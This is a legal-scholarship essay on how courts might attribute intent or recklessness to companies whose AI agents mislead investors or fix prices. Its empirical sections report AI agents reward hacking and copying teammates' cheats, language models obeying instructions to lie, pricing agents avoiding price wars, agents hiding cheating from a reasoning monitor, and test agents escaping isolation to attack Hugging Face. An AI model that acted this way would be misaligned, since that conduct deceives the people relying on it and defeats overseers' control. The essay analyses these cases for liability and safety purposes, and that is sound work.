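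Rachel Leow, a company law scholar, offers a rival account based on the powers that a company allocates or delegates to particular people. Edelman quoted Leow's remark that group agency "has intuitive appeal", but Leow's own approach focuses more on individuals. Bant's argument borrows Leow's point that the real distribution of power in a company can differ substantially from the official hierarchy. If the sales director decides in practice what investors hear, a court could start with her even if the company's rules give that decision to a committee. Leow's approach works well for decisions people make, but it is harder to apply when a company has left the decision to software, because it leads back to whoever had the power to set the software up, and that person may not have known what it would do.

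Edelman's test makes it easier for large companies to know in advance which practices a court will treat as theirs, an advantage that Bant's objection does not address. Suppose the staff of one branch invent a misleading sales script and hide it from head office. The script is not the company's system under his test, but under hers a court would have to decide whether it had been in use long enough, and whether the company's training and bonuses had encouraged it, before treating it as the company's own. Her approach does, however, make wilful ignorance by senior managers less useful.

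### The investor messages as a system of conduct

If a court that accepted systems intentionality tried the investment company under section 89 for knowingly or recklessly making false statements, the relevant system would be the company's whole process for winning investors, including its software, the clerk's approvals and its handling of complaints.

The theory offers a way to decide whether the company made statements that only its software chose, which is difficult under several other doctrines. Edelman's test expressly mentions automated processes, so the statements would be the company's acts if senior people had authorized the system. For Bant, regular use of the system would probably be enough.

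The company clearly intended to win investors, but it is harder to show that it knew the messages were false. Bant would treat the company as knowing the features its system needs to work, but this system can work without falsehoods. The college made its extra money largely from students whom its old checks would have removed, whereas the investment company might have found enough investors honestly. The case would be much closer to the college's if the company had set a target of 900 sign-ups a month after its own tests showed that accurate messages brought in about 200. The system could then have met its target only by misleading people.

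Recklessness fits better. The checking model is again the best evidence of awareness. Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code leaves open whether a particular person must have been aware of the risk, but Bant's theory settles this by letting the court treat the company itself as aware. The court could then treat the unopened log as a decision to go ahead anyway.

As with the pancakes, this inference strengthens the longer the company fails to correct the problem. The last stage below adds a fact to the original case.

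| Stage | What the company does | What a court could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The first false claims go out | It has a checking model and receives 5 complaints a month | An error is plausible |
| Complaints reach 40 a month | It neither investigates them nor changes the system | It accepts the risk of false claims |
| An investor sends proof that a claim is false | It keeps sending the same claim | It knows the claim is false and means to keep using it |

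A real case that Bant discusses, *ACCC v Australian Institute of Professional Education* (2019), falls between the last two stages. The college recruited students through 35 contractors paid on commission. Staff reported many complaints about recruiters to the chief executive, but the college made no significant changes. In the investor-messages case, the complaints stopped at a clerk, so that company's silence is weaker evidence of what it wanted, although a complaints process that ends with a clerk is also part of its system.

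A repeated error is weaker evidence of a company's intent when software makes it. A salesman who makes the same profitable mistake 1,000 times has had many chances to notice it, but a program can send 1,000 messages in a minute because of one setting that nobody has looked at since. A court should therefore consider how many chances the company had to discover and correct the error, rather than how many messages it sent. For example, four months of rising complaints would be far better evidence of intent than 40,000 messages sent in one afternoon.

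### When the design does not reveal the aim

Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making". In her view, a court can identify a company's choices from the default settings and guiding parameters of its software. This works for an ordinary program. If a travel website adds insurance to every booking unless the customer unticks a box, somebody chose that default, probably to sell more insurance.

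This approach works less well for the planning agent. Its settings show that the company wanted sign-ups. The agent came to favor false claims by learning which messages succeeded. No one wrote that preference down, just as no one told the negotiating agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment to bluff.

Suppose the cook has a machine that tries out recipes and keeps whichever cake guests finish fastest, and the machine learns to add rum. The cook's instructions show a wish for guests to finish their cake quickly, but not a wish to serve rum to guests who avoid alcohol. If the cook tastes the cake and keeps serving it, the cook's conduct then does show a wish to serve them rum.

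Machine learning also weakens Bant's argument that a company knows the steps of its system. Bant reasons that the system could otherwise succeed only by coincidence, but a system can also learn steps that work and repeat them reliably when nobody at the company knows what they are. Its success is then poor evidence of what the company knew, and there is less reason to make the company prove a mistake.

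One reply is that the theory can hold even if software is autonomous. Bant may mean only that software cannot bear responsibility, and her theory already covers systems whose parts make their own choices. She discusses *ACCC v Cornerstone* (2018), in which another college paid commission to outside recruiters who had no training in consumer law. The recruiters had no scripts telling them to mislead anyone, and the ACCC did not allege that any officer knew of a specific instance of misconduct. The judge still found that the college's system "reflected a callous indifference" to consumer protection.

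If the recruiters had been software agents rewarded for enrolments, the facts would be much like those in the investor-messages case. This is probably the best defence of the theory, since human recruiters are at least as autonomous as software. But it does not establish an intention to deceive, only indifference, which Bant classes as probably a form of recklessness.

She could also reply that courts should look at what a system does, not at what its designers wrote. On this view, after six months, making false claims is part of how the company wins investors. But this reasoning could turn every persistent software fault into an intention. If a pricing program undercharged customers for six months, nobody would think the company meant to lose money. The investment company, by contrast, profited from the error and had reason to look for it. Those facts justify suspicion, but they concern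 the company's motives and opportunities, which a court cannot infer from the software's behaviour alone.

A court must also decide how broadly to describe the system. The investment company's aim could be "to win investors", "to send whatever wins investors" or "to win investors by deceiving them", and only the last description includes the wrongdoing. Bant says the right level of generality depends on the legal issue, which leaves a good deal to the judge. The judges of the High Court of Australia described the college's aim differently. Gageler and Jagot separated the college's pursuit of revenue from its agents' cheating, while Edelman saw the additional cheating as the means to that revenue. Minutes and emails about the change limited how far their descriptions could differ, but there may be no such documents for a practice that a program developed through learning.

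### Proving a systems error

One practical reason to make the company explain what went wrong is that it holds the logs, the settings and the records of earlier versions. In a civil claim, it might prove that a supplier had replaced the drafting model overnight without notice, or that an employee had tampered with the scoring rule. Correcting the error promptly would help the company most, since Bant treats its response to an error as evidence of what it wanted. She would not accept a bare statement that nobody knew, because a company should be able to explain why it was ignorant of its own system.

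In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution must normally prove a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt. If the company had to prove a mistake, a jury that could not decide whether there had been one would have to convict. Gordon and Edelman did not need such a rule, because the ACCC had direct evidence of why the college changed its process. A legislature could put that burden on the company, and Bant has published a draft statutory provision for adopting her theory.

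A milder rule would require the company only to produce some evidence of an error, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. English law already treats self-defence this way. The rule would lead the company to disclose its records without requiring a court to convict despite reasonable doubt. For software that learns, the company might produce evidence that the harmful behaviour came from training and that the company had no fair chance to notice it.

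The investment company could probably do this for its first few weeks of false messages. By the time complaints had reached 40 a month, it would have to explain why nobody had opened the log. Saying that nobody looked would explain the company's ignorance, but it would not show an error in the system, because for months the system had included no step for checking the log. On Bant's theory, the company would probably be guilty of making false statements recklessly. An English court applying *R v G* and section 250 would still ask which senior manager had been aware of the risk.

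## Harmful aims that arise between AI systems and staff

An emergent aim is a harmful objective that no person chose, produced by the way AI systems and staff interact. In the investor-messages case, the company set its software to get sign-ups, the software learned that false claims win them, and a clerk approved the messages without reading them. The company's best defence is that nobody could have expected this, which becomes less convincing as researchers show how easily such aims arise.

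### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, at least four-fifths of which ran on a single OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

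When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last program and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

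When the file showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty). This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

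Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

The clerk's approvals in the investor-messages case closely resemble the "accepted" label. If the drafting agent can see them, they may signal that false claims are acceptable, although the clerk only meant to clear his queue. The experiments do not prove that this would happen, since no people took part and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a first cheat appears in a real company.

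The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

Every agent in these experiments had written instructions not to cheat. A company will therefore find it harder to argue that it was careful if its only precaution was a line in the prompt forbidding false claims.

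### Vague requests for dishonest results

Staff can also ask for a dishonest result without saying so. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten rolls of a die. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

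| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These results come from a study of 597 people. A second study of 801, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures. Köbis and his co-authors think vague controls make cheating easier because people can have the machine lie for them without telling it to. People who turned the dial, for example, never had to write "report a six when the die shows a two". The 15% figure should be read with care because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

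When people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die task, there was no clear evidence that they asked this of machines more often than of other people, but the machines complied far more often. Three of the four language models tested followed 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and the fourth followed 79%. In the die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's prompt reduced the models' compliance most.

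A company that replaces its sales staff with software may therefore lose people who would have refused to lie. The models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The participants were also playing for cents, with no employer, sales target or colleagues. Delegation also does not make people behave worse in every respect. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people dealing with a language model were about as considerate whether another person had chosen to delegate to it or it had been assigned by chance. This finding is about how people treat someone who delegates, and it does not cover what the delegator asks for.

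Intent is also harder to prove in sales than in the die game. A program can earn the maximum from a die only by misreporting it, so choosing "maximize profit" comes close to asking for a lie. But a sales director who asks for more sign-ups may just want better-written messages. A court would need evidence that she knew how the software would get the sign-ups before treating her request as one for false claims.

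### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Several experiments have tested whether language models that set prices for competing sellers keep those prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that they did when all the sellers used the same model and future profits counted. Prices were 57% above the study's benchmark with GPT-5-mini and 22% above it with DeepSeek-R1. When only immediate profit counted, prices fell below the benchmark. One agent's explanation for its price was that it "avoids engaging in potential price wars".

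The wording of a prompt can change the prices that AI agents set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents given one prompt more often stressed keeping prices up in their notes, while agents given another more often stressed undercutting rivals. When the experimenters inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point, prices rose significantly. A company that tried both prompts and kept the one that produced higher prices would have chosen those prices, even if it never asked the software to coordinate with anyone.

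Rivals in a real market may use different models, so *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an October 2026 experiment, put four different models in one market. Each model came from its provider's cheapest tier and made 44,000 pricing decisions. The prompt told each model that it was the pricing manager of one firm and that demand depended on every firm's price. With each price, the model also had to write up to 40 words about its next step and up to 40 about what it had learned.

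A company that kept such notes would have a better record of why its prices rose than most human pricing teams could give. But simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, where new competitors arrive, customers negotiate and managers overrule the software. These experiments make higher prices a foreseeable risk of using pricing agents, although they cannot show that the agents caused any particular company's high prices.

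### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest real event to a large-scale emergent aim happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

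On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of its Civil Code lets public authorities end a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or disturbs the community. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from them and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

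The complaint refers to several different states of mind:

| What California alleges | What it says about OpenAI's state of mind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight | It knew of the danger |
| It deliberately left out or removed safeguards in training and experiments | It intended to remove the safeguards, which is different from intending an attack |
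| It "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped | It was aware if it ignored them, but only careless if it missed them |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | A careful company would have expected it, whatever OpenAI actually thought |
| Its assurances of strict control and constant oversight were misleading | It need not have meant to deceive anyone |

The case therefore rests on foreseeability and knowledge of the danger, and California does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. This helps explain the choice of laws. The main federal hacking statute punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and by California's own account OpenAI learned of the break-in days later, when Hugging Face told it. Knowledge could still matter to the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court upheld public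 nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

The complaint calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and treats the agents' conduct as the company's own. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta, at a press conference, refused to let the company blame its machines and said that the people who build and run them must answer for what they do. The complaint also blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Australia's Criminal Code allows a company's culture to substitute for a guilty mind, but neither of the two Californian laws does, so here culture serves only as evidence.

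*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Pusateri, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

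Pusateri's first point may show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, which matters if a court asks what a reasonable AI company would have done. But it also makes such an attack harder to call unforeseeable, at least if the labs had identified the problem before July.

### Four origins of a harmful aim

When a company's software pursues a harmful aim, the states of mind that a prosecutor can prove depend largely on where the aim came from. Changing one fact in the investor-messages case can give it any of four origins:

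| Origin | Changed fact | State of mind available |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The sales director asks for messages saying that a fund has never lost money, knowing that it has | Intent and knowledge |
| Rewarded | Before launch, the engineer warns her that scoring on sign-ups alone could produce false claims | Recklessness, or only negligence if nobody saw the risk |
| Tolerated | An investor sends her proof that a claim is false, and she leaves the system running | Knowledge for that claim, recklessness for others like it |
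| Unforeseeable | The scoring rule penalized every false claim, and months of testing had found none | None, and probably no negligence either |

A requested aim is not really emergent, because a person chose it, but it can look emergent from outside if the request was vague. Suppose the sales director tells the engineer to "make the fund's record sound spotless". If she knows that the fund lost 8% in 2022 and that the software will have to hide it, she knows the means as well as the result, and the senior manager test can attribute her crime to the company. The prosecution's difficulty is proving what she knew. A rejected draft that mentioned the loss would be good evidence.

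A rewarded aim comes from a target or scoring rule that made the harm likely, as in the original facts. If the risk of false claims never occurred to the engineer or the sales director, they were at most negligent, which is not enough for section 89. After the engineer's warning, the sales director knows of the risk, and she is reckless if it was unreasonable to go ahead. Operational agency, which uses a system's design as evidence of human fault, is most useful here because a scoring rule may show what its designer foresaw.

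A company that tolerates a harmful aim may have been blameless when the harm began, but it is at fault for continuing after it learned what was happening. A court that accepted systems intentionality could infer this fault from the company's failure to change its system, while an English court would look for a senior manager who knew about the harm.

The unforeseeable category is narrower than it may seem. Suppose the planning agent loses points whenever the checking model finds a false claim, and it learns to use phrases that the checker passes but investors misunderstand. A few years ago a company might have called that unforeseeable, but a careful company would now expect software to learn to get past its checker. As Vaid notes, researchers reported in 2025 that when they trained agents against a monitor that read their reasoning, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

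Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If that is true, a developer can hardly claim surprise when its systems sometimes do harm. But a company can know that AI sometimes misbehaves without knowing that a particular message about a fund is false. If general awareness were enough for knowledge, every user of AI would have a guilty mind whenever its software made a mistake. The allegation also concerns companies that build the most advanced models, and an investment company that buys one may know far less about it.

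### What a first warning changes

A company can move from the unforeseeable category to the tolerated one in a day. Suppose that on Monday a carefully designed and tested system falsely tells investors, for the first time, that a fund has never lost money. The company is not even negligent. On Tuesday an investor phones the sales director and points out that the fund lost money in 2022. She confirms this in the accounts but leaves the system running, and it repeats the claim on Wednesday.

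The sales director now knows that the claim is false and that the system may send it again, although the software has not changed since Monday. If a court accepts that she makes the statements the system sends, she has at least been reckless, and the senior manager test would attribute her offence to the company. She still had no guilty mind when the system sent Monday's message, because she did not learn the truth until Tuesday.

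The effect would be smaller if the investor had reached only the complaints clerk, because the clerk's knowledge would not count as the company's under the senior manager test. A warning that the messages are "misleading" might make the sales director suspicious without telling her which claim is wrong. She would then be wilfully blind only if she avoided finding out. She also needs some time to act, so it may be reasonable to leave the system on for an hour while the engineer investigates, but not for a month.

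She should change the scoring rule as well as delete the false claim, because otherwise she has reason to expect more false claims. Vaid's experiments also suggest acting early. When the shared file did not label a cheat as accepted, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a later experiment in which agents were warned, 82% cheated if the file had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 20% cheated if it had not. A company that has for months let its software treat false claims as successful may therefore need to do more than add a warning to the prompt.

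California draws the same distinction in the OpenAI case with the phrase "ignored or missed". If someone at OpenAI saw signs that agents had escaped and let the tests continue, the company tolerated the danger. If nobody noticed the signs, it may only have monitored its agents badly. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack could have served as warnings.

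Companies can also learn of a risk from another company's accident. After the July 2026 incident, an AI lab that tests similar agents in a similar environment cannot easily argue that an escape was unforeseeable. For most purposes, this raises the standard of care. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the lab had heard of the incident and realized that the same thing could happen there.

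### Why price fixing requires an agreement

Pricing software creates a different problem, because a company may be allowed to keep its prices high on purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. If a petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, drivers pay more, but neither owner has broken this law. They would break it if they agreed on the price beforehand. One reason for requiring an agreement is that a court could not sensibly order a business to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own.

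The law easily covers cases in which software carries out a human agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in an American court to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. They had used pricing software to carry out their agreement, so the harmful aim was one that people had requested.

In *Gibson v Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed its software for recommending room prices, claiming that the software had led to higher prices. The trial judge dismissed their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another through Cendyn, and the guests did not appeal on that point. They argued instead that each hotel's licence with Cendyn was itself an agreement that restrained trade.

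The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, rejected this argument. The licences did not restrict the hotels' ability to compete, because each hotel could ignore the recommendations. Competitors do not restrain trade just by independently buying the same software, even if prices then rise. The guests also did not allege that Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with another. In the case against RealPage, by contrast, the government alleged that landlords' confidential data went into the recommended rents.

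*Gibson* did not decide how the law treats software that learns to avoid price wars without any human agreement. If each company's agent only watches the market and reacts to it, Section 1 probably does not apply. A warning would change little. A manager who reads in her pricing agent's notes that it plans to avoid a price war, and leaves it running, knows what it is doing, but she is allowed to do what the owner of the petrol station does. Attributing a state of mind to the company does not turn independent pricing into an agreement.

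The answer could change if the agents communicated. If one seller's agent offered not to undercut another's and the second accepted, a court might find that the companies had agreed through their software, since American law already recognizes contracts that electronic agents make without human review. The companies would have a stronger defence against criminal charges, because prosecutors must prove intent.

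European Union law also prohibits a "concerted practice", in which companies coordinate without a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. But if an agency did know, a court could presume that it had joined in unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting the message to the authorities.

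### The employee who approves the outputs

The clerk in the investor-messages case is the easiest person to blame because he approves every message. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Such a person can be held responsible for an automated system despite having had little control over it. The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash is a common example, although her job was to watch the road.

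The clerk may not have had a realistic chance to do his job properly. If he must approve 2,000 messages in an eight-hour day, he has about 14 seconds for each one if he takes no breaks. That might be enough time to catch a spelling mistake, but not to look up whether a fund has ever lost money. If he also believes the checking model deals with accuracy, he has little reason to think his approval misleads anyone.

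The clerk could still be guilty if he realized that some messages were probably false and approved them anyway. Under the American rule, the company would be liable for his crime if he had made the statements and acted at least partly for its benefit. Under the United Kingdom's rule, a court might convict him and acquit the company, because he is not a senior manager. That would be the least fair outcome, since the company set his workload and profited from his speed.

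Removing human reviewers would not solve this problem. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people refused dishonest instructions far more often than the language models did, so a reviewer who understands a message and can stop it is a valuable safeguard. The company loses that safeguard when it asks its clerk to approve messages in batches without reading them.

It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time, information and authority to stop a message and knowingly let it through. A compliance officer who reads a false claim and approves it has done wrong, even though software wrote it. A court could distinguish such a reviewer from the clerk by looking at how many messages each had to review, what information came with them and what happened when somebody rejected one. If the clerk approved 40,000 messages and rejected none, the company could hardly present his approval as a serious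 precaution. The sales director would have particular trouble relying on it, because she knew he did not read the messages.

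## Liability that does not depend on intent or knowledge

The doctrines so far all require a guilty mind, or something in a company's files, culture or systems that can stand in for one. The law can also hold a company liable without either, if it runs its software carelessly, if the software causes harm however careful the company was, or if it fails to stop a wrong by somebody who works for it. Such rules make it much easier to compensate the investors in the investor-messages case, but they can't provide everything that a finding of intent can.

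### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If a wrong requires intention, a company might escape liability by giving the job to a program. To prevent this, they propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone actually thought. The people and companies that design, train and use the program would be liable for the risks it creates, and the program itself would not.

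The law already has two ways to impose liability without proof of an actual intention. It can ascribe an intention, as American tort law does when it treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as if she had wanted it. Or it can set a standard of conduct, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would use both, and would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people behind a program would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for trustees, replacing the trustee with software would not lower it.

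Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that there is no reason to give a program the protection that state-of-mind requirements give people, because a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), for example, the United States Supreme Court held that a person who sends threatening messages online is guilty only if he had some awareness that they were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident.

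The program is never the defendant. Ayres and Balkin insist that humans are "the real parties in interest", and the threat of liability can frighten humans into silence. A company that risks punishment for every careless sentence its chatbot writes may stop offering the chatbot. That risk is a serious objection to criminal liability and to rules about public debate, but a weaker one to rules about sales messages, because the law has little reason to protect false claims about an investment fund. Ayres and Balkin's two detailed examples, defamation and copyright, are both mainly civil. They compare a language model that falsely accuses someone of a crime to a badly designed product, and would ask whether its designers had tested it, filtered its output and warned users well enough.

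They also point to a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, which would have covered a case similar to the investor messages. For violations of securities law involving AI, it would have replaced scienter with strict liability, unless the defendant "took reasonable steps to prevent" the violation. Congress did not pass it.

### Bathaee's sliding scale

Six years earlier, Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, had proposed relaxing the intent requirement by degrees. A deep neural network spreads each decision over thousands of artificial neurons, so even its makers may be unable to explain what it did. Emails and cross-examination then reveal little, because the humans did not know what the system would do either. How much a claimant must prove would depend on how closely people supervise the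 system and how transparent it is:

| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The ordinary tests of intent apply | Relying on a system nobody understands is evidence about the user's intent |
| **Less supervision** | The user is liable for careless training, testing or monitoring | The user bears the risk of what the system does |

Suppose a trader's software keeps placing orders and cancelling them, a pattern typical of an illegal trick called spoofing. Bathaee thinks a trader who suspects spoofing but does not monitor or limit the software may be wilfully blind. For wrongs that depend on the reasons behind a decision, he would also shift the burden of proof to whoever used an opaque, autonomous system, who would have to justify its decisions. He accepts that all this would mean revising a wide range of laws.

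The investment company probably belongs in the bottom right of the table. Its scoring rule is easy to read, but the planning agent's learned preference for false claims is not, and a clerk who does not read the messages provides almost no supervision. Bathaee would ask whether it was reasonable to use such a system at all.

A company could hire reviewers just to qualify for the top row. If supervision brings back the ordinary tests of intent, which are harder for a claimant to satisfy, then a clerk who only clears a queue would help the company's legal defence more than its investors. A court using the scale should therefore count only reviewers with the time, information and authority to stop a message.

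### What courts have examined so far

Petrin finds that courts in AI cases mostly ask how the organization designed the system, what control it kept and how it managed the risks. They do not ask whether the AI itself did wrong. Three cases illustrate this.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about claiming a bereavement fare. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

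In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he was accused of embezzlement. An American court ruled for OpenAI. Petrin concludes from such cases that developers are not liable simply for releasing a system that can make mistakes, and that warnings count in their favour.

In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her child's suicide. The court let her case proceed, reasoning that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty to take precautions. The parties later settled.

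None of these courts needed a theory of corporate knowledge to reach its decision. *Moffatt* is the closest to the investor messages, since it concerned a business's false statements to its own customers. A general warning like those in *Walters* would help the investment company much less, because the company sent its messages to persuade people to rely on them.

Petrin would like the law to go further and give companies a duty to use AI safely, one that does not depend on any individual's mistake. That would matter most in countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada, where he thinks a company's liability still usually derives from a wrong committed by a person.

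### Failure to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* comes close to such a duty in criminal law. A large organization commits an offence, punishable by a fine, if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

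Employees, agents and subsidiaries are associated with the organization, as is anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. The prosecution does not have to prove that any manager knew of the fraud. The organization has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. According to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), it must prove this on the balance of probabilities.

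The offence took effect on 1 September 2025. That month, Law360's *HSBC Using AI To Fight Fraud Under 'Failure To Prevent' Law* (2025) reported that HSBC was using AI to look for such frauds, with software that monitors 900 million transactions a month.

This offence is strict only as to the organization's own state of mind, although lawyers often call it a strict liability offence. Somebody must have committed the underlying fraud. The Home Office warns that if that person has not been convicted, the prosecution must still prove the fraud to the criminal standard. The list of frauds omits section 89 of the Financial Services Act, so recklessness about a false statement is not enough. A prosecutor in the investor-messages case would probably rely on fraud by false representation, which requires dishonesty.

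The planning agent probably could not be the person who committed the crime, because "person" in British statutes normally covers human beings and bodies such as companies. The best argument that it could is that it performs services for the company, a question that courts decide under the Act by looking at "all the relevant circumstances". But that test identifies which persons are associated with an organization and does not make software a person. Even if a court read "person" more broadly, it would still have to find that the software was dishonest.

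A software vendor, by contrast, is a person. If it ran the whole campaign for the investment company, it would be performing services on the company's behalf. If it only supplied the software, it would be providing a service to the company, which the Home Office says does not count as acting on its behalf. In either case, the vendor or one of its staff would have to be guilty of fraud, and the prosecutor would face the same difficulty with the vendor as with the investment company.

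The offence therefore applies only when a human or company has committed a fraud. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a case it can cover. A finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed the contract. The director wants the share price to rise and expects to be able to blame the software if anyone complains. Because the dishonesty is the director's, it makes almost no difference who or what wrote the draft.

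WilmerHale also suggests that an employee may be dishonest if she understands that AI can produce false information, sees a real risk that a statement is misleading and approves it without checking. English courts ask what the defendant believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. Such people would probably not call a clerk dishonest if his employer gives him 14 seconds for each message and he thinks the checking model verifies accuracy, but they might if a clerk had noticed that the claims were too good to be true and kept approving them.

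If the clerk were dishonest, the company could be liable for this offence even though he is too junior for section 250 of the 2026 Act to apply. The jury would then consider whether the company's procedures were reasonable. An unopened log and a complaints process that ended with another clerk would be poor evidence that they were. But if everyone was honest, the trial would end before the jury considered the procedures, however bad they were.

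Parliament could remove the obstacle by making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to stop an automated system from misleading investors. This would be better than treating the failure as fraud, which would require a court to decide what an imaginary human fraudster in the software's place had known.

### New rules on excuses, products and developers

California's AB 316 addresses a narrower problem. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). The law's author cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*,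 2025).

AB 316 does not create a new wrong, so a claimant must still rely on an existing one, such as breach of the general duty of ordinary care in managing one's property. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed that duty as existing law when it considered the bill. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company cannot argue that it should escape liability because its software acted alone, but it can argue that no careful company would have foreseen what the software did. Courts may find these two arguments hard to tell apart.

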